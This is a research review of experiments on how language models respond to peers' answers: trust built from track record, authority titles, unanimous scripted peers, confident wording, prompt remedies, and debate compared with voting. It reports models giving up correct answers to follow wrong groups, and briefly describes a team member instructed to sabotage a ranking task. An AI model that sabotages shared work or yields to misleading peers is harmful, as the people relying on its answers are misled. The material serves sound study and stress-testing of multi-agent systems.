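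Each model first answered a question alone, and the researchers estimated its confidence from repeated runs. The model then saw four earlier rounds of the contest and three to six simulated peers' answers to the current question. Supporting peers repeated the model's answer. "Oppose-hard" peers gave the most plausible wrong alternative. "Oppose-easy" peers gave the correct answer if the model had been wrong, or the least plausible wrong answer if it had been right.

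KAIROS defines trust as the share of earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, not the share they answered correctly. Agreement in every round shows only that a peer was as accurate as the model on those questions. The peer may also have the same blind spots as the model, as with the like-minded advisers in Elga's reply.

The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's resistance and receptivity (which KAIROS calls utility) when its peers opposed it.

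| Peers' answer in the current round | Measure | No earlier agreement | Agreement in every earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible wrong answer | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Least plausible wrong answer | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Correct answer | Receptivity | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Earlier agreement made the peers more persuasive, but mostly when they were wrong. For oppose-easy peers, resistance fell by 22.4 points while receptivity rose by only 5.4. The sum of the two rates dropped from 140.7% to 123.7%, so the model became less selective about when to switch. With supporting peers, the model also corrected a smaller share of its own errors as trust rose, from 9.2% at the lowest trust level to 2.9% at the highest.

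Before training, the models' own confidence averaged 0.88 when they kept a correct answer and 0.58 when they corrected a wrong one. But confidence hardly varied with the trust level. Earlier agreement changed which answer a model gave more than how sure it was. Overall, the untrained models were 7.7% less accurate with peers than alone, in relative terms.

### Track record, status and authorship

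In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether a peer's track record or its status influences a model more. The prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The researchers measured how much each description shifted the log-odds of the peer's answer relative to the model's previous answer.

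In a separate test of authorship, the researchers swapped the model's previous response with a peer's, so that each appeared unchanged under the other's label.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of poor record | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |
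| Response labeled as the model's own instead of a peer's | +0.749 | +1.086 | +1.302 |
| Same response in a different position | −0.019 | +0.024 | −0.032 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. The models were right to prioritize track record, since a title is at best indirect evidence of accuracy. It is harder to say whether they gave it the right weight. Raising a peer's accuracy from 50% to 80% on two-option questions should add 1.39 in log-odds, but the prompt said only "strong" or "poor", which a model could reasonably interpret in different ways.

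For Qwen and Llama, labeling a response as the model's own had a larger effect than changing the peer's record from poor to strong. The text was the same either way, so the label added no evidence about the answer. As in the latitude experiment, the models favored what appeared to be their own work. Batra and colleagues tested three models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters each, and no larger or closed models.

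### Teams that know who the expert is

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, examined whether a team can make use of its best member. Four models answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the prompt named the expert.

Telling a team which member is the expert separates two kinds of failure. If the team's result improves, the team had failed to identify the expert. If the team still does worse than the expert alone, it has failed to use the expert's knowledge.

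In some tasks, teams ranked items, for example by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One model received the expert information, and a team's error was the total distance between its ranking and the correct one. Even when teams were told which model was the expert, their errors were 82% larger than the expert's on the Moon task, 59% larger on a similar task set at sea, and 74% larger when ranking candidates in a student election. Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, so the teams' main problem there was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert.

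When all four members had the expert information, their average error on the Moon task was 16.2, close to a single expert's 15.0, so discussion itself added little error. When only one member had the information and the prompt named that member, the error was 25.4.

Judging by the transcripts, the teams compromised too much. In one discussion, the expert gave reasons for not moving a heating unit up the Moon ranking, and another member proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert, while teams whose members deferred more did better. The relationship was not statistically significant on the sea task.

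The researchers also tested teams on five standard benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. They used the answer key to choose the expert separately for each question. The ceiling in the table is the accuracy a team would reach if it adopted a correct answer whenever at least one member had one.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
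| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams that did not know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of this ceiling. When teams were told who the expert was, the shortfall was about 4% to 7% on four benchmarks and 24% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. These teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but their expert was picked using an answer key, which a real team would not have.

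On GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, unlike on the ranking tasks, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap, so identifying the expert was the larger problem. The prompts also differed in how strongly they encouraged deference. The SimpleQA prompt, found by an automated search for better wording, called the expert's answer "known to be correct", which helps explain why the SimpleQA team came so close to the ceiling. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be noise.

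A tendency to compromise can also protect a team. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, and the teams' performance barely declined. They suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. But they ran each condition only three times, and the prompt did not present the saboteur as an expert. A team that deferred more to named experts might be easier to sabotage if the saboteur could claim to be one.

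### Too much weight or too little

In all of these experiments, information about a peer can change a model's answer, usually in the expected direction. The results differ on how much weight models give that information. Gemma gave some weight to an adviser that was no more accurate than chance, while Pappu's teams gave too little to experts named in the prompt.

The type of task probably explains part of the difference. Team members can compromise on a ranking, but they have to pick one answer to a multiple-choice question. Model weakness seems unlikely to be the cause. The ranking teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the MATH-500 team, which included both of these models and two weaker ones, came within about 5% of its ceiling when the prompt named the expert. The comparison is imperfect because results are measured as extra error on the ranking tasks and as lost accuracy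 on the benchmarks.

The format of the prompt also affects how readily a model defers. When its first answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B switched less than half as often under opposing advice, though this made little difference to GPT-4o. The way a question is asked can also reverse which source a model prefers. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they saw the performance of both and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse.

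On the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight. Larger teams fell further short of the expert, even when they knew who the expert was. But each team had only one expert, so larger teams also had a higher proportion of non-experts, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of team size.

Giving each peer too much weight can also leave an expert with too little influence. In the latitude experiment, Gemma treated a 50% adviser like one with 77% accuracy (1.21 in log-odds) and a 70% adviser like one with 96% accuracy (3.18). If these weights added up, three 50% advisers, who were only guessing, would contribute 3.63 and outweigh one 70% adviser. The total would probably be lower, because Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The expert could also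 overreact to disagreement. On the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when the expert changed its advice more often to accommodate the others.

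## Experiments with scripted peers who agree on an answer

A model that knows nothing about its peers' reliability can still respond to what they answer, how many of them agree and how sure they sound. Researchers study these influences by inventing peers and writing their messages. The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but each participant first heard several actors all choose the same wrong line, and participants often went along with them. In the language-model version, the model answers alone, then answers again after seeing its peers' unanimous answer. The researchers choose whether that answer is right or wrong.

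Two studies showed that models conform to scripted peers who agree on an answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took factual questions that a model had answered correctly and had one to nine peers give the same wrong answer. Every model conformed to some degree, and models conformed more often when their initial confidence was lower. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B barely fell when the peers gave varied answers, so the peers' agreement, rather than the conversational format, had misled it.

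Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions alongside six peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, Llama 3.1 70B lost 9.2% of its correct answers, GPT-4o lost 24.4% and Qwen2-7B lost 95.3%.

Weng and colleagues also showed the models the peers' answers to five earlier questions, without saying which were right. When the peers had been right all five times and then gave a wrong answer, the largest models from five series lost an average of 31.3% of their correct answers, compared with 23.5% without the earlier rounds. When the peers had been wrong all five times and then gave the right answer, the models lost 47.2% of their correct answers, even though the peers now agreed with them.

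Some loss of confidence is reasonable in that last case, because support from a group that is usually wrong counts against an answer. If each question has four options and a model estimates the group's accuracy at one in seven after five failures, the group's support should halve the odds of the model's answer against each alternative. The model should then switch only if it had considered its answer less than twice as likely as the runner-up, so losing almost half of all correct answers looks like an overreaction.

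### When models yield

Hussain and Nielbo ran the largest of these experiments, with 23 open models. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and open-ended questions from SimpleQA, and introduced the peers as other AI assistants. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
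| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When models abandoned an answer after a unanimous plain statement from their peers, they switched to the peers' answer between 84% and 89% of the time. If the longer prompt had merely made the models erratic, their new answers would have been more scattered.

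Conformity seems to depend on whether a model can check the answer itself. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models conformed less where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92. Knowing many facts does little to help a model verify one particular number, and on SimpleQA models gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8% of those that were people's names.

More accurate models also conformed less (a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU), while the number of parameters a model used at a time made no difference. Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent, but their clearest comparisons were between models of the same series, where the larger one is usually also more accurate. Size predicts accuracy less well across 19 model families.

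Lucky guesses inflate the conformity rates. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12% of the correct answers on MMLU, and up to 57% on GPQA, could be guesses, and a model has no good reason to keep a guess when four peers disagree. They therefore separately examined answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. These figures may be too low, since the selection favors questions on which the model was hard to sway.

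As questions get harder to check, models yield more often to their peers, whether those peers are right or wrong. Resistance fell from 74.9% on MMLU to 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity rose from 59.6% to 70.0% and 94.3%. A model with less evidence of its own should yield more. However, the sum of the two rates also fell, from 134.5% on MMLU to 111.1% on GPQA and 112.1% on SimpleQA, so the models became less selective about when to switch.

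The most recent models still conform, but only to answers that they find plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested two models each from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini series, including Gemini 4 Argon. To find out which words each model favored, they had it fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times. The model then chose between words 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing a group of peers choose the word it had picked less often.

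When ten peers favored another word that the model itself had often written, that word's share of the model's choices rose by 49 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never written, the average increase was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, and zero if it was far in meaning. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models more readily accept wrong answers they already lean towards.

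Increasing the number of peers from five to ten changed the average effect by less than three points. This makes sense if the peers' answers are not independent, because each extra peer then adds little evidence. Several words could fit each sentence, so a model that switched its answer was not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that peers can influence frontier models, but not how often those models give up a correct answer.

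### Six remedies and one trade-off

Several prompts can make a model resist wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested four remedies adapted from Zhu and colleagues and from Weng and colleagues, plus two of their own. They tested each with both right and wrong peers to measure how much receptivity a model loses when its resistance increases. The table gives the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, in percentage points.

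| Remedy | Change to the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | The model is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
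| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | Switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

The first five remedies require an immediate answer. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, these five and the unmodified prompt fell close to a single downward line on each dataset (R² of 0.80 to 0.90). They call the line a frontier, meaning that a prompt can move a model along it, but more resistance comes with less receptivity.

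Their explanation is that an instruction adds no evidence about the question. Wrong and right peers look the same in the prompt, so a model that becomes more reluctant to switch will reject both more often. Even an instruction to switch only for a good reason had this effect. On MMLU, all five remedies lowered the sum of resistance and receptivity, by amounts ranging from 0.7 points for question distillation to 7.4 for reflection. Whether the added resistance is worth the lost receptivity depends on how often the model and its peers are right.

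Hussain and Nielbo tested remedies that differ somewhat from the originals. Zhu and colleagues proposed question distillation because Llama-3-8B paid most attention to the repeated answers when it conformed. Their method replaced the list of peers' answers with one sentence saying that everyone had chosen the same option. Hussain and Nielbo kept the list and told the model to ignore its framing, so the original version might work better.

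A dissenting peer reduced conformity much more when its answer was correct. On MMLU, conformity fell from 22.8% to 15.3% when one of the four peers gave the correct answer, but fell only slightly when that peer gave a different wrong answer from the others.

Reasoning can give a model evidence that an instruction does not. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall, such as history and law. Reasoning first raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% on the derivable subjects, and had no clear effect on either rate on the recall subjects. Answers to GPQA questions can often be derived too, but these models averaged only 36.9% on them, and a failed derivation does not help a model judge a peer's answer.

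Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the general pattern, although a rater who did not know the results agreed with them on 56 of the 57. A larger problem is that the models gave their first answers immediately and reasoned only when peers were present, so the experiment did not test reasoning without peers. A model that gets a physics problem wrong when it answers immediately may solve it by working through it, whether or not a peer supplies the answer. Part of the gain in receptivity could therefore come from ordinary problem solving rather than better use of peers.

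In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets and found that prompting them to think step by step protected correct answers but made wrong ones harder to correct. The prompt cut the share of correct answers that models abandoned when their peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%. It also cut the share of wrong answers that models corrected when their peers were unanimously right from 52.7% to 32.5%. The model had already reasoned its way to its first answer and could still see that reasoning when it answered again, so wrong reasoning gave it an argument against peers who were right. Working out the answer afresh may help more than reasoning the model has already committed to, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

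### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

In Qu and colleagues' paper, harmful changes rose 47.3 points when the peers were wrong, while helpful changes rose 18.8 points when they were right. The paper's title refers to this gap. Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the peers gave no reasons, and their answers alone might be enough to create doubt but not to solve a problem. Second, harmful changes can happen only on questions the model first got right, and helpful ones only on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder.

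Question difficulty is a weak explanation, because models usually yield more on hard questions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate (the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.777). If that pattern held here, peers with the right answer should have persuaded the model more easily, since they were correcting it on questions where it was weaker.

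The baseline probably explains more of the gap. Qu and colleagues measured both rises against a mixed group of six peers. Three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support.

| Peers | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: three right, three wrong | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All six wrong | 62.9% | – |
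| All six right | – | 51.5% |

The unanimously right group had three more right answers than the mixed group. The unanimously wrong group had three fewer, and all six peers gave the same wrong answer, which is a much bigger change from the mixed group. Compared directly, wrong peers overturned 62.9% of correct answers and right peers corrected 51.5% of wrong ones, a gap of about 11 points instead of 28.

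Looking only at questions that the models first got wrong also holds difficulty constant. On these questions, unanimously wrong peers moved 56.8% of answers to the peers' wrong answer, and unanimously right peers moved 52.7% to the correct one. The first figure may understate the influence of wrong peers, since a model that had already given their answer could not switch to it. Wrong peers may thus have had a modest advantage over right peers with these models.

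Other models are easier to correct than to mislead. On all three datasets, Hussain and Nielbo's unanimous groups were more effective when they were right than when they were wrong: 59.6% against 22.8% on MMLU, 70.0% against 54.8% on GPQA, and 94.3% against 71.0% on SimpleQA. Weng and colleagues report both rates for seven Qwen and Llama models, and in six of them right peers changed a larger share of answers than wrong peers did.

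A group of peers can still do more harm than good if the model is usually right on its own. On MMLU, for instance, the model starts with many more correct answers that the group could overturn than wrong answers it could fix.

### Authority labels

Qu and colleagues also gave some peers a title, such as "team leader" or "research director". When one peer in the mixed group had a title, the share of correct answers abandoned rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, and the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, one title raised the rate of switching to the peers' answer by only two or three percentage points. Agreement among the peers mattered much more than rank. Similarly, in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, a peer's track record mattered more than its status.

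In another test, peers with titles all gave one answer and the remaining peers all gave another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to their answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 points when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues conclude that titles draw models to an answer whether or not it is correct. But each added title also increased the number of peers giving that answer, from one of six to five of six, so much of the increase could come from the group's size. The test does show that the models were no better at following the titled group when it was right.

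### Does a confident tone persuade?

Studies disagree about whether peers are more persuasive when they sound sure. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, claims of certainty were less persuasive than plain statements for at least 21 of the 23 models on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that a confident tone consistently raised conformity compared with a neutral one.

| Study | Milder wording | Stronger wording | More persuasive |
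|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | "I think it is Kings"; "Kings, in my opinion" | "I am sure it is Kings"; "Kings, of course" | Stronger |
| Hussain and Nielbo | "The answer is A"; "A is correct" | "I am absolutely certain the answer is A" | Milder |

The two studies compared different ranges of expressed confidence. Zhu and colleagues' neutral peers mostly presented their answers as opinions, while most of Hussain and Nielbo's plain statements were already flat assertions. Both results could be correct if a peer gains influence by sounding sure but loses it by claiming absolute certainty.

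A less confident tone did not always reduce conformity. Peers who expressed doubt ("Kings? perhaps") lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. In all the models, a full neutral sentence was more persuasive than the single word "Kings", which suggests that natural phrasing has its own effect.

The studies differ in other ways that could affect the results. Zhu and colleagues used smaller models and described the peers as participants in an experiment, not as AI assistants. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, the peers who expressed certainty all seem to have used the same sentence, while the plain peers varied their wording, so the certain group may have looked less like four separate sources. Repetition is probably not the main cause, because the peers who gave a reason also shared one sentence and were slightly more persuasive than the plain ones.

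A third result comes from live debates in *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), where Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each message contained an argument and a confidence from 0 to 1. Both models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent stated higher confidence.

This does not show that the number itself was persuasive. Vamosi and Forkert note that the more confident messages may have contained better arguments. Question difficulty could also play a part, since the models were more confident on easier questions, where a mistaken opponent may more easily see its error. Both models were also prompted to be confident, and neither ever went below 60%, so the debates provide little evidence about how a model responds to real doubt.

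The scripted experiments are better evidence about tone, because the peers' answer stays the same while the wording changes. They suggest that sounding fairly sure can make a peer more persuasive to a small model, but claiming absolute certainty usually makes it less persuasive to models with 14 billion parameters or more. Neither experiment had peers state their confidence as a number, so it is unclear whether "I am 95% sure" has the same effect as "of course" or as "absolutely certain". An experiment could settle this by keeping the peer's answer and argument fixed and changing only the number.

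Peers who express doubt can lower a model's confidence even when they offer no answer. When all six peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment said they were unsure, the models' stated confidence fell by 2.93 points on a ten-point scale. It fell by 0.33 points when the peers all gave answers but split evenly between right and wrong ones.

### What invented peers cannot show

The peers' tone in these experiments is unrelated to whether their answers are correct. Hussain and Nielbo's peers would have claimed the same certainty about any answer the script assigned them. A model would do best in these experiments by ignoring tone entirely, but with real peers that would waste information whenever higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. The results therefore measure how much a confident message influences a model, but they cannot show whether the model would make good use of confidence that does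 reflect accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues invented advisers with stated accuracies, but even the advice these advisers gave did not match those figures.

Yielding to a wrong group is not always a failure of judgment either. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and four peers choose the other. If it assumes that each peer is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent, the log-odds rule lowers its confidence to 12%, and it should switch. If it instead assumes that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four peers count as only 1.6 independent sources, and its confidence should fall to about 51%. The prompts don't give the peers' accuracy or the correlation between their errors, and the peers' messages don't show that the group is wrong, so a model could reasonably switch or keep its answer.

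Some of the measured conformity may not be a response to peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared a wrong answer attributed to a named speaker with one that appeared in the prompt without a speaker. In one test, models changed their answers 51.3% of the time after seeing the named speaker's answer and 91.6% of the time after seeing a repeated wrong answer with no speaker. When a model changes its answer because of unattributed text, it cannot be weighing the reliability of a source.

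The models' initial confidence also predicted poorly which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that less confident models conform more, since a difference that is clear on average can still predict individual cases badly. But it means that a model's high confidence offers limited protection against a wrong answer in its prompt.

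## Answer changes and shared mistakes in live debates

The peers in a live debate are real models, so their answers carry some information about what is right, but reading them may not make a model more accurate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues describe debate with a simple mathematical model in which, on average, it does not change accuracy.

### Debate as a running count

Each debater keeps a count for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's count divided by the total. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every debater that gave that answer, itself included. If the right answer has a count of α out of a total of A, and c of n debaters give it, the new belief in the right answer is:

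(α + c) / (A + n)

Suppose three copies of a model face a two-option question, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each copy is then right 60% of the time. One round can turn out in four ways:

| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | Each copy's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| One | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
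| Two | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Three | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. A single debate can move the copies towards or away from the right answer, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Debate is a martingale here because each copy gives the right answer with a probability of 60%, so on average the right answer gets 60% of the new counts, the same share it had of the old ones.

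Voting helps in this example. Each copy's expected accuracy is 60% both before and after one round of debate, while a majority vote of the three copies is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and 64.2% after it. The vote gets slightly worse because the exchange makes the copies more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem requires a debater's own belief to equal the average belief of the debaters it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, but different models generally do not. Suppose two models each have a total count of 5, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 40%. After they read each other's answers once, their expected accuracies become 74% and 46%, while their average stays at 60%.

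Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model that all read one another's responses. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

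Qwen's result depends on a single arithmetic test, where the plain vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting and debate both averaged about 73%. Llama's result is more consistent, with voting ahead on five of the seven benchmarks. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, two rounds of debate scored within about one point of the vote on every benchmark.

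Such comparisons depend partly on how a program extracts the models' answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% under the extraction rules from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues required a standard final line, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. They also limited each response to 512 tokens. Batra and colleagues later found that this limit cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer. Qwen3.5-9B is a newer model, but the same problem could explain part of the older Qwen's poor arithmetic score in debate.

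### When reading peers can help

In the counting model, an answer gains influence only by being repeated, whether it is right or wrong. Debate can do better if models give more weight to right answers. To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any copy once it gave the right answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. A real system has no answer key, so they also tested a version in which each copy kept its answer if it matched the majority. This reached about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but no better than the plain vote.

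The theorem's assumptions can fail in several ways. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that the theorem does not apply to creative writing, which has no fixed list of answers to count. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each debater adds its own critique of the discussion to the counts, and belief in the right answer rises on average if the critique favors the truth. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), confidence that tracks correctness can have a similar effect.

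*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a model's own checking improves its belief in the right answer. The model counts its peers' answers, then adds extra weight to the answers its checking supports. Its belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds the model's current belief in it. For example, if the model's belief in the right answer is 60%, a check that puts 70% of the extra weight on that answer raises the belief, while a check that puts 55% there lowers it, even though it favors the right answer.

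They also divide debate's gain over the initial vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which at least one model starts with the right answer but the initial vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these answered correctly after debate. N is the share on which no model starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these answered correctly after debate. V is the share on which the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of these answered incorrectly after debate.

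In one test, Zhao and colleagues ran four copies of Qwen3-4B, made slightly different by random parameter changes, on a corrected version of MMLU. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one copy was right on 84.0%, so H was 11.7%. After five rounds, the team was right on 76.3%, a gain equal to about a third of H. By then, no copy had the right answer on any question that the vote got wrong.

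Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models can tell good reasoning from bad by showing Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B a peer's reasoning with every stated answer removed. Judging from the reported figures, correct reasoning raised the log-odds of the right answer by 1.7 to 5.9 compared with a neutral message, while equally long wrong reasoning changed them by between −0.3 and +1.1. A model that followed any argument would have moved about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones, so both models responded to more than which answer the argument supported, at least in these tests of 50 questions each.

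Across five benchmarks and four ways of choosing the team, the same final decision rule gave 76.5% accuracy on the initial answers and 78.5% after three rounds of debate. This comparison does not separate the peers' influence from the effect of answering again. On competition mathematics, the right answer was present but outvoted on 3% to 6% of questions in all four OLMo3-7B teams, yet accuracy after debate was lower than with the initial vote.

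A team of different models can have more right answers to draw on, but it can also include a model that is usually wrong. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports two-round debates in teams drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. The table shows the percentage-point change in the accuracy of the team's vote after debate.

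| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons, although many of the changes are small enough to be noise. A group of two Llama copies and one weaker Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test, even though the stronger model had the majority. These losses are much larger than the slight one in the counting example, so a neutral exchange of answers is unlikely to explain them.

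### Changes that happen without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures how often models change their answers without seeing their peers' responses, using five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions they could then revisit, giving 5,200 initial answers to track. Each copy answered again in three separate runs from the same starting point, once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

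| Condition | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Individual accuracy (disputed questions) | Majority-vote accuracy (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than a third of the answers changed when copies reconsidered alone, so attributing every change after a full exchange to peers would greatly overstate their influence. Seeing peers' reasoning made individual copies more accurate than reconsidering alone, but it did not improve the majority vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens overall.

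To isolate the peers' influence, the researchers looked at the 3,277 answers that a copy kept when it reconsidered alone. After seeing only its peers' answers, the copy adopted one of them in 960 cases (29.3%). It went from wrong to right in 349, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316. Changes that copies made alone had a higher ratio of corrections to new errors (727 to 452).

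The balance depends partly on whether any peer has the right answer. When a copy kept a wrong answer after reconsidering, no peer had the right answer in 49.2% of cases, and a majority of peers had it in only 11.3%. After adjusting for how many peers supported the copy's own answer, the researchers found that copies with a wrong answer and at least one right peer adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time. Copies that started out right adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one when a peer offered it.

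Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers without input from peers. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The rate also depends on the instruction. On GPQA questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A reflection control therefore has to use the same model as the debate and closely matched wording.

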